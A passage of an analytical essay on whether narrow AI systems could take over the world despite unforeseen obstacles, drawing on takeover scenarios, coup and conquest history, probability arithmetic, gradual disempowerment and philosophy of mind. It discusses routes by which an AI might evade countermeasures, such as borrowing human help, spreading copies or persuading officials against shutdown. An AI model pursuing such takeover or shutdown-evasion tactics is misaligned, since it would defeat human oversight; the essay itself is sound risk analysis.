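# The objection that narrow AI systems cannot improvise around unforeseen obstacles

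## What the objection says and what it assumes

One reason to doubt that a specialised AI system could take over the world is that something would go wrong, as in any large undertaking, and a specialist would not know how to respond. Imagine a system that is better than every human at persuasion but has almost no other skills. It plans to win the trust of ministers and generals, one country after another, until they sign whatever it drafts. In the fifth month, a storm cuts the power to the data centre that runs most of its copies. In the ninth, a parliament bans automated systems from contacting public officials. Neither event looks like a persuasion problem. Somebody has to find and pay for new servers, and somebody has to read the statute and work out what it still allows. The system was trained to persuade, and its training included almost nothing about electricity supply or reading statutes.

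An AI system could plausibly be far more capable in some areas than in others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this might have some very strange results. Whether those results could include a takeover depends a good deal on what happens after the system meets an unforeseen obstacle.

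No one has set out the objection in full, so any statement of it has to be pieced together from what different people have said, often in passing and sometimes while arguing for something else.

### The terms

Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, define an AI takeover as an outcome in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. This does not require a coup; in one scenario they describe, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, people hand more and more work to AI systems with slightly wrong goals, and control passes to those systems gradually.

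A narrow system is competent in only one domain or a few, however strong it is there. A general agent pursues goals competently across most domains, including ones it never trained for. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) similarly says that narrow AI needs retraining before it can take on a new task, while a general-purpose system can learn new tasks as it runs. A system's training domain is the set of situations that its training data or simulations covered. An unforeseen obstacle is a barrier that neither the training nor the plan provided for. Improvisation means producing suitable new behaviour in time to get past such an obstacle.

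A situation can be new to a system and still fall within its training domain. In almost every game, a chess program meets positions that nobody has seen before, and it plays them well. For the persuader, winning over a minister with an unfamiliar temperament is still a problem of persuasion. The objection is about problems of a different kind, such as the power cut.

"Narrow" here refers to the range of a system's abilities. A system with a narrow job can still have broad abilities. In Clarke and Martin's "Flash economy" scenario, for example, each AI system runs production in a single industry, but every one of them is superintelligent and could do almost anything. A system with a single crude goal can also be broadly competent.

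Breadth is a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality from 0 to 5, and put the Go program AlphaGo at 1, a Waymo driverless car at 2 and ChatGPT-3.5 at 3. People disagree about the cases in between. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games and a set of video games, as a general-purpose system, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give mastery of board games as their example of level 2. So a claim about "narrow systems" is probably best read as one that weakens gradually as systems get broader.

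### Four premises and a conclusion

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Any attempt at a takeover meets unforeseen obstacles.
2. Getting past them takes improvisation, and improvisation takes general ability.
3. Narrow systems therefore fail once events carry them outside their training domain.
4. Nothing else, whether tools, other AI systems or human helpers, makes up for what a narrow system lacks.

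Conclusion: only a general agent can take over.

The objection does not imply that a general agent would succeed at a takeover, or that it would try. Its conclusion also does not cover every kind of disaster. A narrow system that designs viruses might help somebody kill millions of people without making a decision on anyone's behalf, which would be a catastrophe but not a takeover.

Put this way, with "any", "nothing" and "only", the argument is refuted by a single counterexample. A softer version seems closer to what a sensible person would believe. Suppose a takeover meets *n* unforeseen obstacles and a system gets past each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of getting past them all is *p* to the power *n*. Aguirre makes the same calculation about ordinary office work, where a task of 20 steps needs about 97 per cent reliability at every step to succeed half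 the time. A narrow system that gets past 80 per cent of obstacles has roughly an even chance of getting past three and about one chance in ten of getting past ten. Independence is a generous assumption in some cases and a harsh one in others (a persuader that has found one competent friend may have solved its next five problems as well), but the calculation shows why both the number of obstacles and the odds at each one matter. On this reading, the premises make a narrow takeover less likely without ruling it out.

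**Premise 1** gets some support from a related complaint. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* argues that much discussion of takeover is superficial about practical questions: how far extra thinking power would speed up science, how hard it is to build new kinds of weapon, and whether an AI could manipulate large groups of people. These are doubts about general AI, though. If the obstacles are bad enough, they stop general and narrow systems alike, and generality no longer determines whether a system succeeds.

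A related argument is that people will have checkpoints, moments at which they can still step in. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that people who count on checkpoints after a superintelligence arrives underestimate what it could do. It could manipulate people, break into computers, or work itself so deeply into power grids and financial networks that switching it off would do serious harm. That may well be right about a superintelligence, but these are different skills, and a narrow system built for persuasion has only the first. This supports the objection, because the standard answer to "we would stop it" depends on a breadth of skills that a narrow system lacks.

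A route to takeover with few surprises would count against the first premise. The route might be so short that little has time to go wrong, or people might give control away, as in Christiano's scenario, so that nobody resists until late. Evidence that past seizures of power went more or less to plan would also count against the premise.

**Premise 2** makes two claims, and either could be false on its own. The first is that surprises call for improvisation. Sufficiently broad preparation can sometimes replace it, as when a system with copies in five countries keeps running through a power cut. The second is that improvising takes general ability. A specialised system that found its way around a problem quite foreign to its training would count against this claim. Aguirre offers evidence for it: driving is nominally a narrow task that fairly small AI systems do fairly reliably, but he says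 the last stretch of reliability has been hard to reach because it takes extensive knowledge of the world. If "general" just meant "able to improvise", the second claim would be true by definition and no experiment could test it.

**Premise 3** follows from the second premise, but researchers can also test it directly by putting strong specialised systems into situations that their training left out. Aguirre, who favours narrow systems, concedes that their narrowness may leave them with weaknesses in unusual cases or weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. The premise requires that the systems fail in such situations, so it would be undermined if they got somewhat worse but kept working. For example, a system that persuades two thirds as well as usual might still be the most persuasive participant in a discussion.

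The opening example seems to weaken **Premise 4**, because after the storm the persuader doesn't need to understand electricity. It needs to telephone an engineer. Breadth that a narrow system gets from tools, other AI systems or people is *borrowed generality*, and persuasion is the ideal skill for getting it. A program that predicts protein shapes has no comparable way of getting help, so the premise could be true of one narrow system and false of another equally strong one. Some systems already borrow in modest ways. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that a Waymo car may ask for human assistance in unusual cases, and they stress that adding tools or memory to a model can change what kind of agent it is. Evidence against the premise would have to show that a narrow system can get help quickly enough, and that whoever provides the help will keep providing it after noticing what it is for.

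A defender could answer that a narrow system together with its tools and helpers is a general agent, so the conclusion stands. This keeps the conclusion's wording but loses most of its content. People wanted to know whether a system that looks narrow when it leaves the laboratory can be dangerous in this way, and on the defender's new reading it can.

### A case that few people have studied

Little has been written about this. Clarke and Martin compared seven prominent takeover scenarios and sorted them mainly by three variables: whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and in what way the systems' goals have gone wrong. Their list of further variables includes generality and agency (roughly, the capacity to make and carry out long-term plans towards large goals), but only for completeness, because all seven scenarios involve highly agentic, generally capable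 systems. This is true even of Christiano's scenario of gradual handover, which quite a few readers had thought was about narrow AI.

Their fifth footnote is the closest thing to a source for this question. In it they say they would welcome more scenarios of takeover by agentic, narrow AI, which "don't seem to have been discussed very much". They set aside takeover by systems without agency as implausible because, they argue, such systems are by definition worse than humans at planning for the future.

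The objection is therefore about a system that can plan a takeover but is still narrow. This combination is odd and may be unstable. A plan for capturing governments requires some grasp of what governments are, and a system that understands that much about the world is already somewhat general. Aguirre remarks that pushing hard on any one of autonomy, generality and intelligence tends to raise the other two. This may be why so few people have written about the case, though they may also have just found superintelligence more interesting.

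Expert opinion does not fill the gap. Clarke and Martin cite a survey in which leading researchers in AI safety and governance supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and assigned probabilities to how it happened. The median respondent gave half of the probability to three of the seven scenarios, all involving general systems. On average, respondents gave about a quarter to war and misuse and another quarter to "other", which would have to include a narrow takeover along with every other unnamed scenario.

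One of the few narrow scenarios on record involves a system that is hardly more capable than its rivals but has one trick that works on everyone, such as manipulation, a deadly technology or breaking into computers. The scenario assumes that human society has a weakness one trick can exploit, and that finding this weakness takes no broad research effort. The sketch is one paragraph long, and nothing in it goes wrong for the system. Someone who accepts the first premise will think it leaves out the interesting part, which is how the system would respond if something did go wrong.

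### What depends on the answer

Some proposals for governing AI treat narrowness as a safety feature. In the clearest of these, Aguirre argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Developers of systems high in all three would face strict liability, which holds them responsible for harm even if no one proves them at fault, and in some cases personal criminal liability. A system that is weak, passive or narrow could qualify for a safe harbour with ordinary fault-based liability. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would stay under the rules that already apply to it. As regulation is introduced, systems that qualify for safe harbours would be regulated more lightly.

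Aguirre also wants hard caps on the computation used for AI, starting at 10^27 arithmetic operations in total. These caps would rarely limit a narrow system. By his figures, AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did.

European law already makes a distinction of this type. The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of models that display "significant generality". The heaviest duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, apply only to providers of the most advanced of these models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a speech transcription model whose training took 10^24 operations. That is ten times the figure at which the Commission normally presumes a language model to be general-purpose,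 but these duties don't apply if the model only does transcription well. Nor do they apply to a chess program trained with the same number of operations. Other parts of the Act may apply to such systems because of how people use them.

If the objection is sound, rules like these draw the line in the right place for takeover risk. They would also do some good indirectly, since Aguirre expects the liability to discourage companies from building full general intelligence and to shift their money into smaller, more specialised systems. If the objection is unsound, the same incentive would encourage companies to build strong specialised systems that are only lightly supervised. How much that matters depends largely on the fourth premise. Aguirre hopes to combine limited components into composite systems that are general and highly capable as a whole. He wants humans in firm control of the composite,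 but he assumes that the breadth a component lacks can come from outside it, and a rule that classifies systems one at a time could miss a combination that nobody designed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) offers a rival approach that does without the distinction. It bases policy on particular dangerous abilities, such as expert-level virology or fully autonomous AI research, regardless of what else a system can do. Aguirre partly accepts this approach in a footnote, where he says that an expert virology system should probably face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. This exception is sensible and compatible with the objection, because the worry about a virology system is mass death, not a takeover.

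The leading AI systems of 2026 are broad. A single model writes software, does mathematics, holds conversations and operates a computer, so the objection gives no reason to worry less about a takeover by such a model. It is relevant to the specialised systems that companies still build alongside the broad ones, and to laws that would encourage them to build more.

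## How many unforeseen obstacles a takeover would meet

The first premise, that a takeover would meet unforeseen obstacles, is easy to accept. But the objection has force only if these obstacles are numerous and hard enough to affect whether a narrow system succeeds. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to work out the odds of AI killing off humanity, and there is no scientific way to count what would go wrong for a takeover either. We can still look at where obstacles come from, how they add up, and what happened to people who tried something similar.

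### Chance events, breakdowns and countermeasures

Some obstacles are chance events, such as a storm, an epidemic or the sudden death of a minister the system spent months winning over. Others affect the system's own resources, as when servers fail, a bank freezes an account by mistake or a helper resigns. The rest are countermeasures by opponents who have noticed some of the system's activity and want to stop it.

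A long plan will run into chance events however clever the planner is. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base this on chaos theory, which studies systems where small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an error multiplies by *k* at each step, making the initial error *m* times smaller adds only log *m* / log *k* steps of reliable prediction. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of pinball, where the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely lets you predict only about four more bounces. Weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, and Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important parts of human behaviour are unpredictable too.

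AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories in which an AI system makes one carefully chosen remark and a long chain of consequences ends in disaster. The chain will include an event that no intelligence could have predicted.

The surprises wouldn't necessarily stop the plan. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if unpredictability ruled out long plans, humans couldn't carry them out either. A planner can also sometimes control a chaotic system; a fast enough vibration holds a double pendulum upright. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* notes that nobody can forecast a hurricane months ahead, but a government can change its tax and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people live on the coast. Someone in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* remarked that a good planner would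 choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. These replies seem right, but the planner may have to keep intervening. AI Impacts points out that anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their inputs every day to keep up with the growing uncertainty.

Breakdowns become more common as an operation grows. If a plan relies on a thousand things, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given month, at least one will fail in about 63 per cent of months. But the same kinds of breakdown also recur. Servers fail in much the same ways everywhere, so a system can train on those failures and keep spares.

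Countermeasures are the hardest obstacles, because an opponent can choose them. Suppose a system faces ten kinds of problem, and gets past nine of them 99 per cent of the time but the tenth only half the time. If each kind is equally likely to arise, the system has a 0.94 probability of getting past any one problem and a 0.74 probability of getting past five in a row. If an opponent discovers the weakness and presents the tenth kind every time, the probability of getting past five in a row falls to 0.03. Narrow systems are vulnerable to this because they are very bad at some kinds of problem. Strong game-playing programs have lost to opponents who searched for such weaknesses, as a later section describes.

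Opponents will also have AI. AI Impacts discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones, so people with narrow AI tools could compete even with a superintelligence. Their evidence includes Swedish data showing that doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts doubts the conclusion, and the data have other explanations (perhaps chief executives need charisma more than intelligence). But the conclusion is much easier to believe when people are competing with a narrow system instead of a superintelligence.

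*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three countermeasures against a dangerous AI system that has spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. An AI that relied on persuasion could try to talk officials out of ordering any of these, but it could reach very few people once the internet was down.

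Opponents need time and information before they can deliberately obstruct a takeover. In an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was behind the attack. Until defenders know this, they can't target the attacker's weaknesses, so for a while the attacker may face little more than accidental obstacles.

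### Soares on long tasks

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a more general argument that long tasks require working around surprises, though he was addressing a different question. People had remarked that AI systems didn't seem to want anything, and the systems of the time were also poor at long tasks such as large engineering projects. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact. Plans keep running into unexpected problems, so a system that reliably reaches a distant target has to notice when something has gone wrong, understand it, and find another way to the same target. Soares uses "wanting" only to describe this outward behavior.

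Soares argues that even a very capable system could not work everything out beforehand, because the full plan would be too big. Researchers who tried to write down in advance what they would do after every possible experimental result would need an enormous decision tree. With twenty uncertain events and three possible outcomes for each, the tree would already have about 3.5 billion branches.

Commenters disputed what this proves about wanting. One asked why a system couldn't work out the best next action each time something new happened, without any lasting wants. This may be a good reply to Soares, but the commenter still accepts that new things keep happening, which is all the first premise requires.

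Another commenter suggested that carrying out a plan requires responding to events and getting back on course, but designing something, such as a rocket, might not. A system could perhaps produce the design in one go, the way a language model answers a question. Human engineers would then build a prototype, discover what their specification had left out, and ask again with a better specification. The commenter thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, would find this implausible because good engineering itself involves trying ideas, seeing them fail and changing course. The commenter found that view less convincing as language models improved.

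Whoever is right about engineering, a takeover needs more than a design. Somebody has to build what was designed, pay for it and protect it from opponents. In the rocket example, many surprises still arise, and the engineers deal with them. So the distinction shows how a narrow system could contribute to a long project without facing the obstacles itself, but not that the obstacles go away.

One commenter noted that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans but does nothing if its opponent flips over the board. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book about superintelligence, uses chess to support the opposite view. We can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, but we can easily predict that it will beat us. With a big enough advantage, the number of surprises hardly matters.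 This holds as long as the opponent keeps playing chess, but people who were losing control of their governments would have every reason to do the equivalent of flipping the board.

### The arithmetic

The table below extends the earlier calculation to twenty independent obstacles. The chance of getting past each one is *q*, and the chance of getting past all *n* is q^n. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows *n* or *q* for any real takeover.

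| Chance of success per try | Tries at each obstacle | Chance of getting past all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 0.85 |

A system with a 0.95 chance of getting past each of twenty obstacles fails to get past them all about two times in three. If a system with a 0.80 chance per try gets two independent tries at each obstacle, its chance of getting past each one rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, and its chance of getting past all twenty rises from about one in a hundred to almost one in two. A system that can try again after a mistake might therefore be more likely to succeed than a more capable system that can't.

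However, a narrow system may not gain much from second tries. Trying again makes sense after bad luck, but if the system failed because it doesn't understand the problem, it will probably fail again for the same reason, and its chance of success stays near 0.80 however often it tries.

Correlation between obstacles makes a system more likely to get past all of them. Suppose a system is equally likely to be one that gets past 99 per cent of obstacles or one that gets past 61 per cent. Its average success rate is 80 per cent, and its chance of getting past all twenty obstacles is about 41 per cent, almost entirely because it might be the better kind. Treating the obstacles as independent, with an 80 per cent chance of success at each, would give a chance of about 1 per cent, which is far too low.

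Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes a mistake of this sort. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that he had to pass six stages and had at most a 50 per cent chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 75 per cent. Trump's earlier victories were evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so Silver should have given him higher chances at the later stages.

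Multiplying the probabilities is fine if each one takes the earlier successes into account, but people find this hard to do in their heads. Arbital also warns that a listed stage may turn out to be unnecessary, as the last of Silver's six did, and that a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages. Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning like this. That seems too strong, but anyone who uses the calculation to dismiss narrow takeover should expect the reply that they picked *n* = 20 because it gave a small number.

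One commenter on Soares's argument suggested measuring the combined probability of obstacles instead of counting them, which avoids having to decide arbitrarily where one obstacle ends and the next begins. If a system succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the events it is helpless against can have at most a 10 per cent chance of happening in total. A defender of the objection therefore has to show that the combined probability of problems outside the system's domain is far more than 10 per cent.

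Many attempts could also succeed where one would fail. If each has a chance of 0.01, as in the third row of the table, about sixty independent attempts give an even chance that at least one succeeds. Risk researchers call a model conjunctive if several things all have to happen and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who treats AI catastrophe as requiring six conditions, with Soares, who thinks any of several conditions could cause one. Real risks are usually a mixture of the two, and q^n describes only one route.

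But listing alternatives can exaggerate as easily as listing stages, and *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* makes that comparison in its title. Sixty copies of one system would share its blind spots, so if all of them fail at the same obstacle, sixty attempts are worth little more than one. The early failures would also alert people, and later attempts would meet defences that the first did not.

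Opponents who learn have a similar effect within a single attempt. Suppose the system has a 0.95 chance of getting past the first obstacle, and its opponents learn enough to lower that chance by one percentage point at each new obstacle. By the twentieth, the chance is 0.76. The chance of getting past all twenty is then 0.04, compared with 0.36 if the chance had stayed at 0.95. A system that learned faster than its opponents would see its chances rise instead, so a long contest favours whoever adapts better.

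### What happened to people who tried

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo examines three conquests in which small forces quickly took control of large regions. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He knew very little about the empire of several million people that he hoped to conquer. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace, then learned that a Spanish force twice the size of his own had arrived to arrest him because his expedition was illegal. He marched to the coast, defeated the force and took the survivors into his army. Meanwhile, people in the capital were turning against the men he had left there. He returned and was besieged there, fought his way out with heavy losses, and formed a new alliance, some of whose members later deserted him. Smallpox then killed many people on all sides.

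This is good evidence for the first premise. In about two years, Cortés met an epidemic, a quarrel within his own side that became a battle, and determined resistance, and hardly any of it can have been in his plan. But he won anyway, so his case is weaker evidence that obstacles would stop a takeover. Kokotajlo attributes the success of all three conquerors to somewhat better technology combined with strategic and diplomatic cunning, and says that they were good at learning important details and improvising. He takes this to show that an AI system wouldn't need godlike powers to take over. The lesson for a narrow system is more mixed, because strategy, diplomacy and fast learning in unfamiliar surroundings are very different skills.

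Some readers thought Kokotajlo underrated the role of disease. He replied that Cortés had already made considerable progress before smallpox arrived, and that Afonso, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, had no help from plague. Either way, three famous victories can't show how often such attempts fail.

Coups provide a larger sample. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 472 succeeded, 408 failed and 281 got no further than a conspiracy. So plotters succeeded in about 54 per cent of the coups they launched. If each coup had involved twenty independent obstacles, the plotters would have needed about a 97 per cent chance of getting past each one. With five obstacles, they would have needed about 88 per cent. Either coups meet few serious obstacles or plotters are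 good at overcoming them.

Coup plotters tend to wait for a good moment, and they are often insiders. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who keep a list of coup attempts, count only those by the military or other elites within the state. These people already have troops, official positions or well-placed allies, and they want to control only one country. An AI system would usually start with fewer of these advantages and need to take control of more. A registry of coups also can't include plots that nobody discovered, many of which presumably failed. Still, the coup figures count against a version of the premise in which obstacles defeat nearly every attempt to seize power.

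### If the takeover is fast

An attempt that is over in a day might meet only two or three unforeseen obstacles, so even a system with *q* = 0.80 would have a fair chance. Opponents would also have no time to learn during a fast attempt, and anything they learned afterward would come too late if the effects were irreversible. This is a serious objection to the premise, and it explains why a system with one devastating skill might be more dangerous than one with several useful skills.

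An AI would have to prepare for a takeover and deal with what follows. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes his work with an engineer and a mathematician on whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. They found that it would be very hard, though not impossible, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough. It would also have to keep going without human support, because the collapse of society wouldn't kill everyone. In a pandemic, for example, some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to deal with them separately.

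Extinction is a much harder goal than takeover, so these findings don't apply directly. A takeover might leave almost everyone alive and need no follow-up of that kind. But the preparations look similar, and they are slow. Getting access, keeping the plan secret and holding on to helpers could each go wrong before anything dramatic happens.

A single decisive act also gives up the chance to try again. If it only partly works, the system has revealed itself and its opponents know what to look for. A very fast plan therefore has a small *n* but needs a high *q* at the few obstacles that remain.

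### Catastrophe without takeover

Another objection to the premise is that an AI system could do terrible damage without coming close to a takeover. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, the AI researcher Kaj Sotala disputes the common assumption that only a superintelligence would be dangerous. He argues that superintelligence is worrying because it would have the abilities needed to take over the world, so an artificial general intelligence with only those abilities would be just as worrying. He calls them crucial capabilities, and discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples. How much of a capability would be dangerous depends on the world's defences, and sometimes very little is enough. For example, a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

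Sotala also counts smaller advantages as dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as one that would let an AI achieve complete world domination. Sotala adds the *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and cause ten million or more deaths.

He is writing about an AGI with uneven abilities, so he doesn't claim that a purely narrow system could take over. It is also hard to describe an AGI that has only the abilities a takeover requires. If a takeover involves many unforeseen obstacles, those abilities include dealing with them, so the AGI may be rather broad. This difficulty doesn't apply to a catastrophe short of a takeover, because a system could cause ten million deaths and then fail at the next obstacle.

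This is why destroying has to be distinguished from governing. An attack that killed much of humanity and wiped out the attacking system would leave no AI making decisions about the future. Axios remarks that "doom" means different things to different people, and technical terms can be ambiguous in the same way. Bales (2025) cites two examples of existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord: a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. A system that can only destroy might cause the collapse, but a dictatorship needs somebody to run it.

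Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that most discussions of takeover try to show that AI systems might gain vast power, but that it takes a further argument to show that humans would lose theirs. He distinguishes three ways this could happen: AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people, they might prevent people from building decent lives, or humanity might lose its influence over the direction of civilisation. He concludes that the most radical losses would require AI to have extremely strong forms of power, and that the case for expecting that is speculative. Widespread destruction could easily ruin people's lives without giving AI lasting control over the survivors.

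Sotala describes how a catastrophe can make takeover easier for the next dangerous system, by weakening institutions and making long-term planning harder. In one of his scenarios, many AI systems suspect that a rival will soon become more powerful, so they act early despite poor odds, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. These attempts all fail as takeovers, but the obstacles that stopped the first few may be gone when a later system tries. A low chance of success per attempt is therefore not very reassuring if attempts are common and destructive.

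### If people hand over control

A takeover might meet no resistance at all. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any AI system trying to seize it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work to function. As AI replaces that work, the pressure to look after people weakens. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions may lose to one that lets AI make them faster, and governments face the same competition from rival countries. The paper compares the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them.

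In this scenario, companies and governments remove the obstacles. If a regulation stands in the way of a profitable system, the company selling it lobbies against the regulation. If the servers need more electricity, somebody builds a power station because doing so is profitable. People might notice and try to stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would succeed, since economic power can buy political influence, and attempts to protect people through the state make them more dependent on the state.

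Sotala describes a smaller version of the same idea, in which an AI system officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong and no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it. A narrow system could plausibly reach that position in a single area of business.

This is the best objection to the first premise, because the premise is about takeover attempts and here nobody needs to attempt a takeover. But it doesn't show that narrow systems could take over in this way. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI differs from earlier technology because of its breadth. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. AI might compete with people across nearly all cognitive domains, leaving them no other work to move on to. A large collection of narrow systems might together cover the same domains, but one narrow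 system wouldn't. In Sotala's scenario of gradual takeover, narrow systems come first, but upgrades give some of them general intelligence before AI makes all the decisions.

While people still maintain the servers and staff the police, they can fix what goes wrong, but they can also refuse to. Kulveit and colleagues count such refusals among the ways people keep states tied to human interests. Once machines have replaced these people, the machines have to cope with whatever goes wrong. A gradual takeover by narrow systems is still possible, because people might keep doing the work without using their leverage, as employees often do. But while the systems have human help, people tend to keep control as well.

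### Keeping power

Whoever gets control then has to keep it. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days, which is sensible for a list of coups but a very weak standard for a takeover of the world. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 and soon captured the emperor, but by Kokotajlo's account Spanish dominance wasn't complete until 1572. In between, a puppet ruler escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of reinforcements, and the Spaniards fought one another.

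The longer an AI system rules, the more obstacles it meets. If it meets five serious ones a year and has a 99 per cent chance of getting past each, it has about a 61 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 13 per cent chance of lasting forty. A system that looked secure during a short seizure of power would probably lose that power eventually.

The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that ruling never gets easier, because rulers collect taxes, promote loyal people and disarm their enemies. The Inca rebellion failed partly because its leader's followers became discouraged, and the Spaniards went on to put down later rebellions. A narrow system in power would have far more money and many more people to call on than it started with, and it might use them to make up for the skills it lacks. It would also face problems of government that had little to do with the skill that got it into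 power, and its subjects would have years to discover what it was bad at.

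## Whether improvisation requires general intelligence

The objection's second premise is that getting past unforeseen obstacles requires improvisation, and that improvisation requires general ability. Whether this is true depends partly on how real systems behave and partly on what "improvisation" and "general" mean, which people were debating long before computers existed.

### Descartes and the universal instrument

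Descartes gave the oldest version of the premise in *Discourse on the method* (1637). He imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and proposed two ways of telling them apart from us. First, a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched, but it couldn't arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, as the dullest person can. Second, a machine might do many things as well as we do or better, but it would fail at others, and its failures would reveal that it wasn't acting from knowledge. Reason, he wrote, is "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", while a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. He thought it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for practical purposes, that any machine could contain enough arrangements to cope with everything in life.

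Descartes judged animals the same way he judged machines. Many animals do some things better than we do and are hopeless at others. He argued that if their skill came from reason, they would have more reason than us and would beat us at everything, so it must come from the way their organs are arranged. He compared them to a clock, which measures time better than we can without reasoning.

Descartes's argument is close to the modern premise. He thought that each situation in life needs its own arrangement, and that there are too many situations for a machine to have an arrangement for each. The weak step is the assumption of one arrangement per action. A chess program doesn't store a reply for every position, because there are far more positions than any computer could hold. It applies one procedure for choosing moves to all of them. Descartes also set a higher standard than a takeover requires.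 His machine had to act in all the occurrences of life, but the persuader in the opening example only has to deal with the obstacles it meets.

Descartes's inference from failures is also doubtful. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some areas with poor performance in others, and sometimes to make errors that few humans would make. They argue that such errors don't by themselves show that a system lacks general intelligence. But they agree with Descartes that excellence at one kind of task, such as an IQ test, is no evidence of ability at others. So an AI system's success at persuading ministers is no reason to expect it to cope with a power cut, though one silly mistake about electricity wouldn't prove that it can't.

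### Turing on rules and behaviour

In 1950 the computing pioneer Alan Turing replied to a related argument, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. Its first premise is that nobody can write down what a person should do in every circumstance. A rule may tell drivers to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both lights show at once. Stopping is perhaps safest, but this may cause some difficulty later. Turing agreed with all of this. The remaining steps are that a person with a complete set of rules would be no better than a machine, that people have no such rules, and that people therefore can't be machines.

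Turing pointed out that something without a complete set of rules might still be a machine. He distinguished rules of conduct, which people can know and act on, from laws of behaviour, which describe what their bodies do, such as squeaking when pinched. People clearly lack complete rules of conduct, but they may still obey complete laws of behaviour, and Turing could think of no circumstances in which we could say we had searched long enough to rule such laws out. Even simple laws can be hard to find. He had written a small program that returned a sixteen-figure number for any sixteen-figure number it was given, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one.

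The same distinction applies to narrow systems. A driverless car that meets a red and a green light together will do something, even if its designers never thought of the case, because its software produces some output for any input, but that output may not be suitable. Turing's reply removes one reason for thinking that machines can't improvise, without giving grounds to expect a narrow machine to improvise well.

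### Ashby's law

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) contains a precise version of Descartes's point about numbers. Ashby asked how many different responses a system needs to keep things as they should be while the world disturbs them. His examples of such systems, which he called regulators, included thermostats, automatic pilots and animals trying to stay alive.

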